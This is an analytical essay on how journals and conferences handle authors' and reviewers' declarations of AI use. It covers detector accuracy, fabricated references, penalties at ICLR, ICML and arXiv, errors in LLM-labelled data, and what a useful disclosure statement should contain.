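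Estimates for whole journals can be misleading because writing in some fields resembled LLM text even before ChatGPT. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied the mixture method, which estimates AI use from word frequencies, to papers from 2021. With one benchmark for all countries and fields, the method wrongly attributed 4.4% of the text to AI on average, and 17% in economics and management and in the humanities. Separate benchmarks for each country and field left the average about the same but removed most of the variation between groups. A journal should therefore compare its papers with those it published before ChatGPT, as the AACR did.

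Such a baseline also helps to interpret differences between fields. In Karr and colleagues' sample, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues suggest that the detector may be responding to the longer, more academic words common outside the sciences. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so greater use of AI seems a more likely explanation.

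### What authors declare and what detectors find

*AI and the research assistant* recorded detector results and declarations for 13,713 economics working papers issued between January 2023 and October 2026. If the two measured the same thing, they would mostly flag the same papers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI use declared | 137 | 855 |
| No declaration found | 1,002 | 11,719 |

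The detector flagged about one in seven of the papers that declared AI use, and about one in eight of the flagged papers had a declaration. In total, 137 papers had both. If flags and declarations were unrelated, about 82 papers would have had both. Allowing for differences between series and years raises that number to 108, which is not far below the actual count.

The main reason is probably that the detector scored only prose from the introduction and body, while many declarations cover other uses of AI. Among declarations that specify how AI was used, about four in five mention coding, data, literature searches or analysis, not just writing. An AI-written regression script, for example, leaves no trace in the prose. The 1,002 flagged papers without a declaration did not necessarily break a rule, because declaring AI use in a working paper is largely voluntary.

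At *JAMA Network Open*, Wolfrath and colleagues counted only declarations of help with writing, so declarations and flags should have matched better. The detector flagged only six of the 15 declaring papers (40%), though with so few papers the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Some of the other nine may have contained too little AI text to pass the detector's 10% cut-off, and the detector may have missed others. It flagged a larger share of invited commentaries (6.7%), which seldom contain new data for AI to get wrong, than of original investigations (2.2%).

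When a detector does flag a paper, the editor still doesn't know whether an LLM drafted, translated or edited the text. Evanko and Di Natale encountered the same limit. Better tools may eventually separate some of these uses. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a simple classifier distinguished AI-edited from AI-generated text with 93% accuracy, but AI-edited from human text with only 70%. EditLens, a detector that estimates the extent of AI editing, was better at distinguishing edited text from human text (up to 93% accuracy) than from generated text (at most 78%).

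### Checking the paper itself

Detector scores, drafts and chat logs are evidence about how authors produced a paper. An editor can check the paper's references, code and data without knowing whether AI was involved.

Looking up references takes the least effort. Software can compare them with a bibliographic database in seconds, and a person can then search for the unmatched ones, some of which will be genuine books or misspelt titles. If five out of fifty remain and each takes three minutes, the search takes a quarter of an hour. This is enough to catch references to works that don't exist. But somebody has to read a work to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and at ten minutes each, fifty references would take more than eight hours.

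Rerunning code requires the script, the data, the right software and someone who can fix whatever fails. A small regression might take an hour, while a large simulation might need weeks of computing. If the rerun succeeds, the editor knows that the code and data produce the numbers in the paper, but not that the code is correct. The script that silently dropped patients with missing entries would pass, because it gives the same wrong answer every time. To find that error, a reviewer would have to read the code or rewrite the analysis from the methods section. Either could take days for a complicated study.

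Raw data would make the same error easier to find, because the reviewer could see that the hospital's file contained more patients than the analysis. He could also look for duplicate records and impossible dates. A carefully invented dataset might still pass these tests. Someone has to compare the file with hospital records to establish that the patients exist, and usually only the authors' institution can do that. This is likely to be the most expensive of the three checks, since it takes expert time and, for patient data, arrangements to protect privacy.

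In mathematics, a program such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so the proof's validity does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

None of these checks reveals who did the work, which still matters for credit. An editor can ask the author to explain why she chose a particular model, but a good answer shows only that she understands the analysis. Someone else, or an AI, may have written it. Logs and signed metadata could provide better evidence of how the work was done, if authors kept them.

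### Which statements an editor can verify

Suppose the epidemiologist in São Paulo declares that a named chatbot translated her paper, that a coding agent wrote the regression script, that she fitted the same model by hand in a second program, and that she checked every reference.

Her statements about checking are the easiest to test. If she supplies the data and both scripts, a reviewer can run the scripts and compare the estimates. He can also look up the references, and if one doesn't exist, she did not check them all properly. He cannot tell whether she ran the second script before submitting, but that hardly matters if the estimates agree.

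The editor mostly has to take her word for what she says about the tools. A high detector score would support the claim that an LLM worked on the text, but it wouldn't show that the LLM translated the text rather than drafted it. A detector for prose provides no evidence about the script. The editor also can't confirm from the finished paper which chatbot and version she used or how much of the work it did.

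A declaration that no AI was used is even harder to verify. An editor can occasionally refute it because the author has left in a phrase such as "As an AI language model". Gray puts the number of such blatant cases at a few dozen, among several million papers a year. In other cases, a high score from an AI-text detector casts doubt on the declaration, but a low score doesn't confirm it. The usual sentence accepting full responsibility is a commitment, so it contains nothing to verify at submission.

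A journal that wants declarations it can check should ask for the scripts and, as PLOS reportedly does, for an account of how the authors tested the AI's output.

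## What happens when the rules are broken

An editor who suspects that a declaration is missing or false usually cannot prove it, so the first step is to ask the author. Few journals have decided what to do after that. In *From policing authors to stewarding science*, Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the AI policies of 11 medical journals, ICMJE and COPE, and named enforcement and peer review among the critical gaps. The firmest penalties come from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, and from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. All three have mostly imposed these penalties for reasons other than a missing declaration.

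### From a suspicion to a decision

An editor or reviewer may notice a stray chatbot phrase before publication, or a detector may flag the text, and an outside reader may notice signs of AI use after publication. COPE publishes flowcharts for handling problems such as manipulated peer review and duplicate publication, but editors at a COPE forum in July 2025 were still unsure how to handle suspected undeclared AI use. In *From Detection to Disclosure*, Zhou and Soulière (2025) knew of no uniform, formal guidance and recommended treating such cases like suspected undeclared conflicts of interest. Soulière sits on COPE's council, but the advice is the two authors' own.

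Suppose the epidemiologist in São Paulo submitted her paper without a declaration and a detector flagged her introduction. Under this advice, the editor would write to her neutrally to say that parts of the manuscript look consistent with AI assistance, and ask whether she had used any tools. If she replied that a chatbot had translated the paper, she would add a declaration and the review would continue. The editor should not reject the paper on suspicion alone, but could reject it if her answers did not settle the concern. If evidence of research misconduct emerged, the journal could refer the case to her university.

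This procedure is lenient toward the many authors who are confused about the rules. But an author who doesn't disclose AI use also loses almost nothing, because she can still add the statement when the editor asks. The procedure may be riskiest for an author who used no AI but was wrongly flagged, since she has nothing to add and may struggle to satisfy a sceptical editor.

Once the paper is in print, the editor must choose between a correction and a retraction. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out a workflow based on COPE's guidance, though COPE did not write it. The workflow reserves corrections for small errors that involve no misconduct and, like COPE's guidelines, treats undisclosed AI use as misrepresentation that can justify retraction. A paper with sound results and undeclared chatbot prose could be corrected or retracted, depending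 on whether the editor considers the omission misconduct. Always retracting would mean withdrawing a large part of the recent literature, so editors will presumably correct most omissions or leave them alone.

COPE's retraction guidelines are firmer about timing. According to Retraction Watch, an editor who is convinced an article is seriously flawed or misleading should retract it as soon as possible, without waiting for uncooperative authors or for a university to finish its investigation. If resolving a credible concern will take several months, the journal should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose investigations have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that the timetable is too vague. He thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision, but says it can take many months.

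A ban on future submissions goes beyond any of Zhou and Soulière's steps. Venues that impose one have written their own rules for it.

### Papers with chatbot text left in

The best evidence on how publishers treat clear cases comes from Academ-AI, Alex Glynn's public collection of papers with signs of undeclared AI use. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analyses the first 500 examples. Glynn found them mainly by searching Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots, such as "as an AI language model", and then read each result to rule out innocent explanations. Many of these cases are unusually easy to prove. Almost half of the papers mention the date of the chatbot's last update or the limits of its training data, and another 58 contain "regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT.

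Publishers had changed or retracted 15 of the 500 papers, or 3%. They retracted six, formally corrected five and silently edited five, with one paper counted twice because it was silently edited and later formally corrected. The median formal notice appeared 104 days after publication. Retractions took a median of 50 days and corrections 120, but with only 11 notices the difference could be due to chance.

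The 3% figure understates how often established publishers acted. Many of the papers appeared in obscure journals, some of which had no valid serial number or used another journal's. Glynn attributes 104 of the 500 papers to major publishers. All 11 formal notices came from well-known publishers, such as Elsevier, PLOS and Sage, so these publishers acted formally on about one paper in ten. Some of the papers were recent, and notices may have followed later. Even so, one in ten is a low rate for papers that still contain a chatbot's stock phrases.

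The corrections were often poor too. Only one of the five brought the article into line with the journal's rule on declaring AI. In another case, the acknowledgements now disclosed the use of ChatGPT, according to the notice, but the article contained no such disclosure. A review of a possible COVID-19 treatment still had a sentence beginning "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023" after its erratum. That sentence reports that clinical data were limited, but it describes what was in a chatbot's training data, and readers cannot tell whether the authors looked for anything newer.

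The retractions offer little evidence that journals retract papers solely for a missing declaration. According to one notice, the authors' use of AI had broken the journal's policy but was not the reason for the retraction. Another notice referred only to "nonstandard phrases". Frontiers took three days to retract a paper whose AI-generated figures included a rat with impossible anatomy. IOP Publishing came closest to punishing authors for not disclosing AI use when it retracted a physics paper in 2023 and described the failure to declare as a "violation".

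The words "regenerate response" appeared in the reference list of a paper that *PLOS ONE* has since retracted. This prompted someone to check all 76 references, and 18 seemed not to exist. Glynn points out that nobody might have looked if the authors had copied the chatbot's output slightly more carefully. Bradford reports that Glynn has since urged publishers to retract clear cases faster.

### Fabricated references at ICLR and arXiv

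For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of an LLM, both in the paper and on the submission form. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, it announced that it would desk reject papers that had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. But the organisers would act only if an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, found concrete evidence such as false claims or fabricated references. They would use detectors only to help choose which papers to examine. An undisclosed paper written entirely by an LLM would therefore probably have avoided desk rejection under this policy if someone had carefully checked it for errors before submission.

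ICLR (2026) reports that it enforced its rules against authors largely by looking for fabricated references. Software compared each paper's references with bibliographic databases and the web. It wrongly flagged many references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed every flagged paper. ICLR desk rejected all papers with confirmed fabrications and let their authors appeal. It did not publish a separate count of these papers, but it desk rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for procedural and content violations of all kinds.

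Mohapatra and Pruthi counted 6,948 ICLR submissions without a separate statement on AI use. Some of those papers' authors had used no LLM or had declared its use elsewhere. But even if ICLR had made all 779 desk rejections for non-disclosure, it would have rejected only about one in nine of the papers without a statement. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication, whether or not it had declared AI use.

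arXiv also lets authors use AI as long as they disclose it, but its new penalty concerns unchecked output. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM produced. According to 404 Media, his examples included fabricated references and a leftover note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers from the experiments. Dietterich's reasoning is that an author who missed something so obvious cannot be trusted on the rest of the paper.

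A moderator has to verify the evidence first, and authors can appeal before a ban becomes final, according to TechSpot. Under Dietterich's announcement, banned authors who return must have each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can post it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier (2026) that only some authors will face that condition, depending on why arXiv suspended them, and that it will typically end after three papers.

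arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, which it trusts to identify and discipline whoever posted the paper. This is practical, but it means that someone with three co-authors can lose a year because of a colleague's invented reference, while a physicist in a large collaboration probably won't.

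Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv's volunteer moderators faced 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to Gault (2026). Sigurðsson adds that tools for catching AI errors do not stay useful for long, because AI systems improve and authors adapt.

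In October arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once, without requiring evidence of a breach. Dietterich explained that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's. Under the limit, moderators don't have to decide how a paper was produced, but honest authors who write a lot are restricted too. Total submissions did not immediately fall. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September, though October is a day longer.

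### Reviewers as a test of prohibition

Bans on AI are more common for reviewers than for authors, partly because a reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into an outside chatbot may breach confidentiality. Many reviewers use AI anyway. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,645 researchers in which 53% of reviewers had used it, though only 19% had used it for analytical tasks such as assessing methods or statistics.

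The AACR's journals show that a ban by itself may achieve little. Evanko and Di Natale found fewer flagged reviews after the ban of late 2023, but the fall was small enough to be chance, and it soon reversed. In 2024 the detector flagged an average of 87 reviews a quarter, almost twice the number before the ban, although the total number of reviews had barely changed. Evanko and Di Natale do not mention any penalties for reviewers who ignored the ban.

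ICML did impose penalties. Its 2026 conference had two policies on LLM use in reviewing. One banned LLMs completely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers stated which policy they wanted to follow, and authors could insist on the ban for their own papers. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the ban.

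In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that 506 reviewers broke ICML's ban in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Instead of general AI-text detectors, ICML used a purpose-built method that mostly catches people who paste a chatbot's output straight into the form, and a person then verified every case. Agarwal and colleagues estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that even one review was wrongly flagged. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the method was easy to evade and information about it was public for most of the review period.

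The penalty depended on the reviewer's role. ICML requires submissions to have a designated "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other papers in return. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban. It rejected no papers over the other 108 offenders, who were not reciprocal reviewers. ICML deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had broken the ban. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also lets the conference share the names of people who violate its ethics rules with other conferences and journals that ask for them.

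Rejecting the papers gave reviewers a strong reason to comply in future, but it punished co-authors who may have known nothing about the reviews. Agarwal and colleagues do not mention appeals, though they thank reviewers who wrote in to accept responsibility. They stress that they did not judge the quality of the reviews.

ICLR, by contrast, allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an analysis that classed 21% of the reviews, or about 16,000, as fully AI-generated. ICLR ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. The area chairs treated the flag, like extreme brevity, as one possible sign of a poor review. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in the reviewer pool. A reviewer who hid her use of an LLM but submitted a sensible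 review was unlikely to be penalized.

### What the penalties encourage

Most of these penalties would have applied even if the person had declared everything.

| Who | What led to the penalty | Would a declaration have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at ICLR | Fabricated references | No |
| Authors on arXiv | Fabricated references or leftover chatbot notes | No |
| Reviewers under ICML's ban | Any use of an LLM | No, because ICML had forbidden it |
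| Authors in Glynn's collection | Chatbot phrases, or worse problems found alongside them | Sometimes, if the AI use was otherwise acceptable |

An author who wants to stay out of trouble therefore gains more from proofreading than from disclosing AI use. ICLR and arXiv have made the loss from exposure (F in the earlier formula) large for careless authors, but the chance of exposure (p) remains close to zero for anyone who removes the obvious signs. Glynn worries that authors will find it easier to disguise AI-generated text than to check it properly.

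His worry applies more to some penalties than to others. An author can avoid a penalty for leaving chatbot text such as "regenerate response" in a paper by deleting the phrase, without correcting any errors. To avoid a penalty for fabricated references, an author has to check that the references exist, which careful authors should do anyway. Penalties for fabricated references therefore improve papers a little, even if they never persuade anyone to disclose AI use. They don't help with mistakes in the analysis code, which a database search can't find.

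Punishing the failure to disclose AI use, in itself, would require something like ICML's conditions: a rule with no vague threshold, explicit agreement to it, and evidence that does not depend on writing style. Journals rarely have all of these for authors. They could still increase the penalty for nondisclosure in cases they have already proved. If an editor confirms that a reference is fabricated and the authors admit that a chatbot supplied it, the journal could impose a longer ban if they had declared no AI use than if they had disclosed it.

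## Which errors a declaration would reveal

Penalties for false declarations can improve the literature only if true declarations help somebody find or avoid mistakes. How much they help depends on the mistake. Most concerns about AI in research involve fabricated references, wrong conclusions from data that an LLM labelled, mass-produced papers from public datasets, polished prose that hides weak work, and invented data or images. It is easiest to judge how much declarations would help with each by first assuming that every author tells the truth about using AI.

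### Fabricated references

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, 4,046 of the 97.1 million references they checked matched nothing in any database. These references appeared in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the precision of the audit's software as 91%, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be real.

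Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint archives for titles that no database contains. They counted only the excess over the rate before ChatGPT, because some references had always failed to match due to garbled text or obscure sources. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science archive. They estimate that 146,932 fabricated references entered the four archives in 2025.

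Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is about 20 times that of Topaz and colleagues, who found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, or roughly 0.013% of the references they could check. Topaz and colleagues may have used stricter filters. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real works as fabricated. They subtracted a baseline, which removes only errors that stay constant, and authors may have begun to cite more obscure material after 2022.

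Audits of this kind can mistake software errors for fabricated citations. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) reported in January that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. In November he replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012. His original software had read the references from PDF files and added stray text to their identifiers. None of the 939 citations it had labelled as phantoms were fabricated.

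Computer science conferences have higher rates of untraceable citations than biomedicine. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined nearly 18,000 papers from three language-processing conferences. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) checked every paper from four high-performance computing conferences. It found no untraceable titles in the 2021 proceedings but some at all four conferences in 2025. Its count includes real papers cited under a reworded title.

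| Papers | Share with at least one fabricated reference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, 2025 | 0.2% | HealthDay |
| Biomedical, early 2026 | 0.4% | HealthDay |
| Language processing, 2024 | 0.3% | *HalluCitation Matters* |
| Language processing, 2025 | 2.6% | *HalluCitation Matters* |
| High-performance computing, 2025 | 3.7% | Bienz and colleagues |
| Surveys about LLMs, September 2025 to January 2026 | 8% | İlter |

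Fabricated references may become less common as authors move to newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were fake, and found that recent models rarely invent any. Published papers lag behind the models, though, and the rate of fake references in them was still rising in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

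An editor with reference-checking software can find a nonexistent title without a declaration. A declaration could still prevent the error if writing it makes authors look up their references, but the findings of Bienz and colleagues give little reason to expect this. All four conferences they studied required authors to acknowledge AI use, and no authors acknowledged using it to generate citations. The researchers could not prove that AI had produced the untraceable citations. In one other paper, a genuine reference contained a web link with a tag that ChatGPT adds, though the authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammatical edits.

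Declarations are more useful for references that pass software checks. Nine of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's study combined the subject of a real paper with invented authors, and two of those also carried the real paper's identifier. Zhao and colleagues consider it more common for authors to cite a real paper for something it never claimed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes fabricated references, which are detectable, from ideas credited to the wrong source, which are not. A reviewer who knows that an LLM summarised the literature has a reason to read a few of the cited papers.

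Detection is only part of the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints through to journal publication and found that 85% of the fabricated references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged, all but about 45, remained uncorrected.

### Data that an LLM labelled

Social scientists often turn text into numbers, for example by labeling thousands of politicians' posts as hostile or harmless, and an LLM can do the labeling cheaply. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), by Baumann and colleagues, measured how often using LLM labels leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 13 million labels from 18 LLMs on 37 tasks and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%.

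A fairly accurate model can still create a false finding. Suppose that politicians of two parties write hostile posts equally often, 20% of the time, and that an LLM labels 1,000 posts from each party. It catches 90% of the hostile posts in both. But party B's members are more sarcastic, so it wrongly marks 10% of their harmless posts as hostile, compared with 5% of party A's. The shares it reports are

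party A: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

party B: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.26

With samples of this size, a four-point gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researcher therefore reports a difference that does not exist, even though the labels are 92% accurate.

Errors that affect both parties equally tend to hide real differences. If the LLM correctly labels 70% of hostile posts and wrongly labels 10% of harmless ones as hostile in both parties, the measured gap is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the true gap. A real difference of five points is then measured as three, which is no longer significant here. Missed effects were the more common error in the study, at 31% to 59% depending on model size.

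The obvious safeguards did not work well. Accurate labels and careful prompts did not prevent wrong conclusions, which were no less common on tasks where human experts agreed perfectly. Statistical corrections reduced false findings to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited claims about LLMs and found that 44% had largely stopped being true by September 2026 and another 34% had weakened. The one-in-three figure may therefore be too pessimistic for current models.

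A truthful declaration helps most here. If the paper says only "we coded the posts for hostility", readers will assume that people did it. A reviewer who knows that an LLM did it can ask for its error rate for each party. Another researcher who knows the model and the prompt can check whether the result holds when the posts are relabeled by hand or with a different model, since rerunning the same model would mostly reproduce the same mistakes.

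Even a detailed declaration can omit important information. For example, a researcher who tries ten wordings of a prompt and keeps the one that gives a significant result can truthfully declare that prompt without mentioning the other nine.

### Formulaic papers from public data

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews with physical examinations, and anyone can download the results. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *PLOS Biology*, found 341 papers that used it to link a single factor to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 up to 9 October. Many of the papers did not correct for false discoveries, and some analysed only certain years of the survey without a clear reason.

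Suchak and colleagues inferred that AI played a role because the papers multiplied as LLMs became available and an LLM makes it easy to fill in such a template. They did not show that AI had analysed the data or written the text of any particular paper, and somebody with a statistics package and an existing paper to copy could do the same work more slowly. Commercial demand also plays a part. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) describes paper mills, businesses that use AI-supported techniques to produce fake papers at scale and sell them to researchers who need publications.

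A declaration would do little here, even if paper mills told the truth. Suppose someone tests 100 factors against 50 conditions. If none of the links is real, about 250 of the 5,000 pairs will still be significant at the 5% level, and each can become a paper. "An LLM wrote our analysis code" would be equally true of one of those papers and of a careful study that tested one hypothesis. Reviewers need to know how many pairs the authors tested and why they chose the years they analysed, but AI disclosure rules rarely require either.

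### Prose that no longer signals quality

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, studied preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Researchers who appeared to use LLMs posted more papers than before. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they did.

Using AI to polish a paper's prose adds no errors, but it makes the writing a less useful guide for editors, who used to rely on it partly when sorting many submissions quickly. If everyone declared AI help truthfully, editors could in principle ignore the polish in papers that declared it and keep rewarding good prose in the others. But a declaration without details doesn't distinguish a corrected comma from a rewritten paper, and the remaining reward would go mostly to native speakers. Editors would do better to stop counting good prose in any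 paper's favour, which they can do without declarations.

A reader might also infer too much from a declaration. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway with 402 Americans who were not researchers. The participants expected less accurate work from a scientist who delegated part of a study to an LLM than from one who delegated it to a PhD student. They did not know how the scientist had checked the output.

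### Invented data and images

No comparable measurement seems to exist for data or images that AI invented. Fabricated references can be counted because databases list nearly everything that authors can legitimately cite, but there is no similar database for checking data such as patients' blood pressure readings. Editors mostly learn of clumsy fakes, such as the image of an anatomically impossible rat in a paper that *Frontiers* retracted, and these are a poor guide to how many competent fakes go undetected. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite warnings that fabricated images may be harder to detect than copied text and do more damage, but they don't estimate how common such images are.

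In practice, a disclosure rule won't reveal deliberate fraud, because a truthful declaration would amount to a confession. It is very useful for catching mistakes in honest work with synthetic data. Suppose a team has an LLM generate 300 imaginary patients to test its software and accidentally leaves the records in the final file. If the methods section mentions them, a reviewer can ask what happened to them. Otherwise the records look like plausible patients, and the reviewer has no reason to suspect any of them.

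### Who declares

Not all authors tell the truth, and careless authors may be especially unlikely to. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 papers contain fabricated references, which is close to the 2025 rate at the language-processing conferences, and that only 2% of those papers declare AI use, compared with 10% of the rest.

| | Papers | With fabricated references | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use declared | 984 | 4 | 0.4% |
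| Nothing declared | 9,016 | 196 | 2.2% |
| All papers | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

A journal that gave extra scrutiny to the 984 papers with declarations would find at most four defective ones. If it picked 984 papers at random, it would expect to find about 20. Picking only from papers without declarations would raise that to just about 21, because nearly all papers lack one. Given these numbers, the journal should ignore the declarations and check the references in every paper.

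In general, if *d* is the share of papers with a defect, and *a* and *b* are the shares of defective and sound papers that declare AI use, then

P(defect | declared) = da / [da + (1 − d)b]

This is larger than *d* only when *a* is larger than *b*. An association between AI use and errors isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues found more untraceable references in arXiv papers whose abstracts looked more AI-written, so AI use probably predicts this defect. Whether a declaration also predicts it depends on who is willing to declare.

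Declarations can help identify defective papers even if careless researchers declare AI use less often than careful ones. Suppose that all defective papers and 40% of sound ones involved AI, and that careful researchers declared it in a quarter of the sound papers where they used it. Then 10% of all sound papers would include a declaration. Papers with declarations would be more likely to be defective than papers without them as long as careless researchers declared AI use in more than 10% of defective papers. But if 95% of sound papers involved AI and a quarter of those included a declaration, that threshold would rise to about 24%, so careless researchers would have to declare almost as often as careful ones.

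The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed 2%, and the evidence for that figure is indirect. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with untraceable references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on similar papers, and that small teams had higher rates of such references. Authors who declare AI use may have more resources. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie compared papers by the same economist and found that those declaring AI use credited about half a research assistant more on average and were a tenth longer. The extra assistants appeared only in papers that declared using AI for tasks such as coding and data work.

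Together these findings suggest that the people who declare AI use are not the ones who invent references. But the findings come from different fields, and length is a poor measure of care. The JAMA Network's figures point the other way, since manuscripts with declared AI use were less likely to reach review there. ICLR knows which 2026 submissions had confirmed fabrications, and it could nearly settle the question for its own field by reporting how many of them had declared AI use.

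### The missing study

No published study appears to have tested whether papers with declarations later need more or fewer corrections or retractions, or whether errors become rarer after a journal introduces a disclosure rule. The study by He and Bu measured AI use, which can rise without any increase in errors. Bienz and colleagues found untraceable references at four conferences with a disclosure rule. They did not compare these with similar conferences that had no rule, so it is unclear whether the rule prevented any errors.

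An earlier step in the argument is also untested. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that no known study has tested whether an AI-use statement by itself changes a human reviewer's rating, and it tests AI reviewers instead.

A large conference could run the necessary experiment on its submission form. It would randomly assign authors to see either the usual question about AI or a detailed one asking what the AI did and how they checked its work. Adding a third group with no question would test whether asking has any effect, though the organisers would have to suspend their disclosure rule for that group. After the deadline, people who did not know which form an author had seen would check every reference and rerun the code from a random sample of papers.

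The experiment should count errors directly, because retractions take months or years and, judging by Topaz's figure, journals take no action on most known cases. The checkers would also need the answers from the form, because many declarations don't appear in the published paper.

The rarer the error, the more papers are needed. At the 2.6% rate of the language-processing conferences, about 1,800 papers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a form that halved the number of papers with fabricated references. ICLR receives more than enough submissions for that. At the biomedical rate of one in 277, each group would need about 13,000 papers, which a large publisher could supply but a single journal could not. A publisher would probably have to assign whole journals to each form, which would raise the number of papers needed.

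*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reports that ICML ran a randomised experiment in 2026 to compare its policies on reviewers' use of LLMs, and that ICLR will make its section on AI use mandatory from 2027. Comparing errors before and after ICLR's change would be easier than running a new experiment but less convincing, because the models will have improved in the meantime.

### What a useful declaration contains

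Many rules give authors little idea of what to write. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy by May 2026, and that 29 of the 35 borrowed closely from four professional societies. None of the four specified which details a declaration needs. The ACM's sample sentence describes ChatGPT as generating parts of the work "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author who copied it would be reporting AI use in almost every part of the work, so a reviewer would not know which parts to check.

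According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the GAMER Statement, a reporting guideline for generative AI in medical research, recommends that authors report the tool's specifications, how they prompted it, its role, how they verified the content, and how they protected private data. A reviewer can then see which results depend on the AI and use the description of the verification to judge how far to trust them.

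For the study of hostile posts, a good declaration would name the model and its version, give the prompt in a supplement, and share the posts with their labels. It would then describe the check: "Two people labelled 540 posts from each party without seeing the model's labels. The model marked 22 of 432 harmless posts from party A as hostile, and 43 of 432 from party B." A reviewer would then see that the four-point gap might come from the labelling.

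That check takes a lot of work because it covers more than half of the 2,000 posts. A smaller sample could easily miss the difference between a 5% and a 10% error rate. With 150 posts from each party, the researcher might find six mistakes in one group and twelve in the other and reasonably attribute the difference to chance. Reporting the size of the sample therefore matters as much as reporting that there was one, since "We manually validated the labels" could describe a check of 1,080 posts or of 20.

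For code, the author should add the results of her tests to the script. With the merged patient records, she could report how many patients each file had before the merge and how many remained afterwards. Anyone reading those numbers, including the author as she typed them, would notice the missing patients.

The model's name and prompt matter more when people cannot inspect the output. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the roughly five million references that their first search had failed to match and to discard those that were not academic works. This reduced the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.3%. Nobody will review five million decisions by hand, so to check them another team would have to repeat the step, using the same model and prompt.

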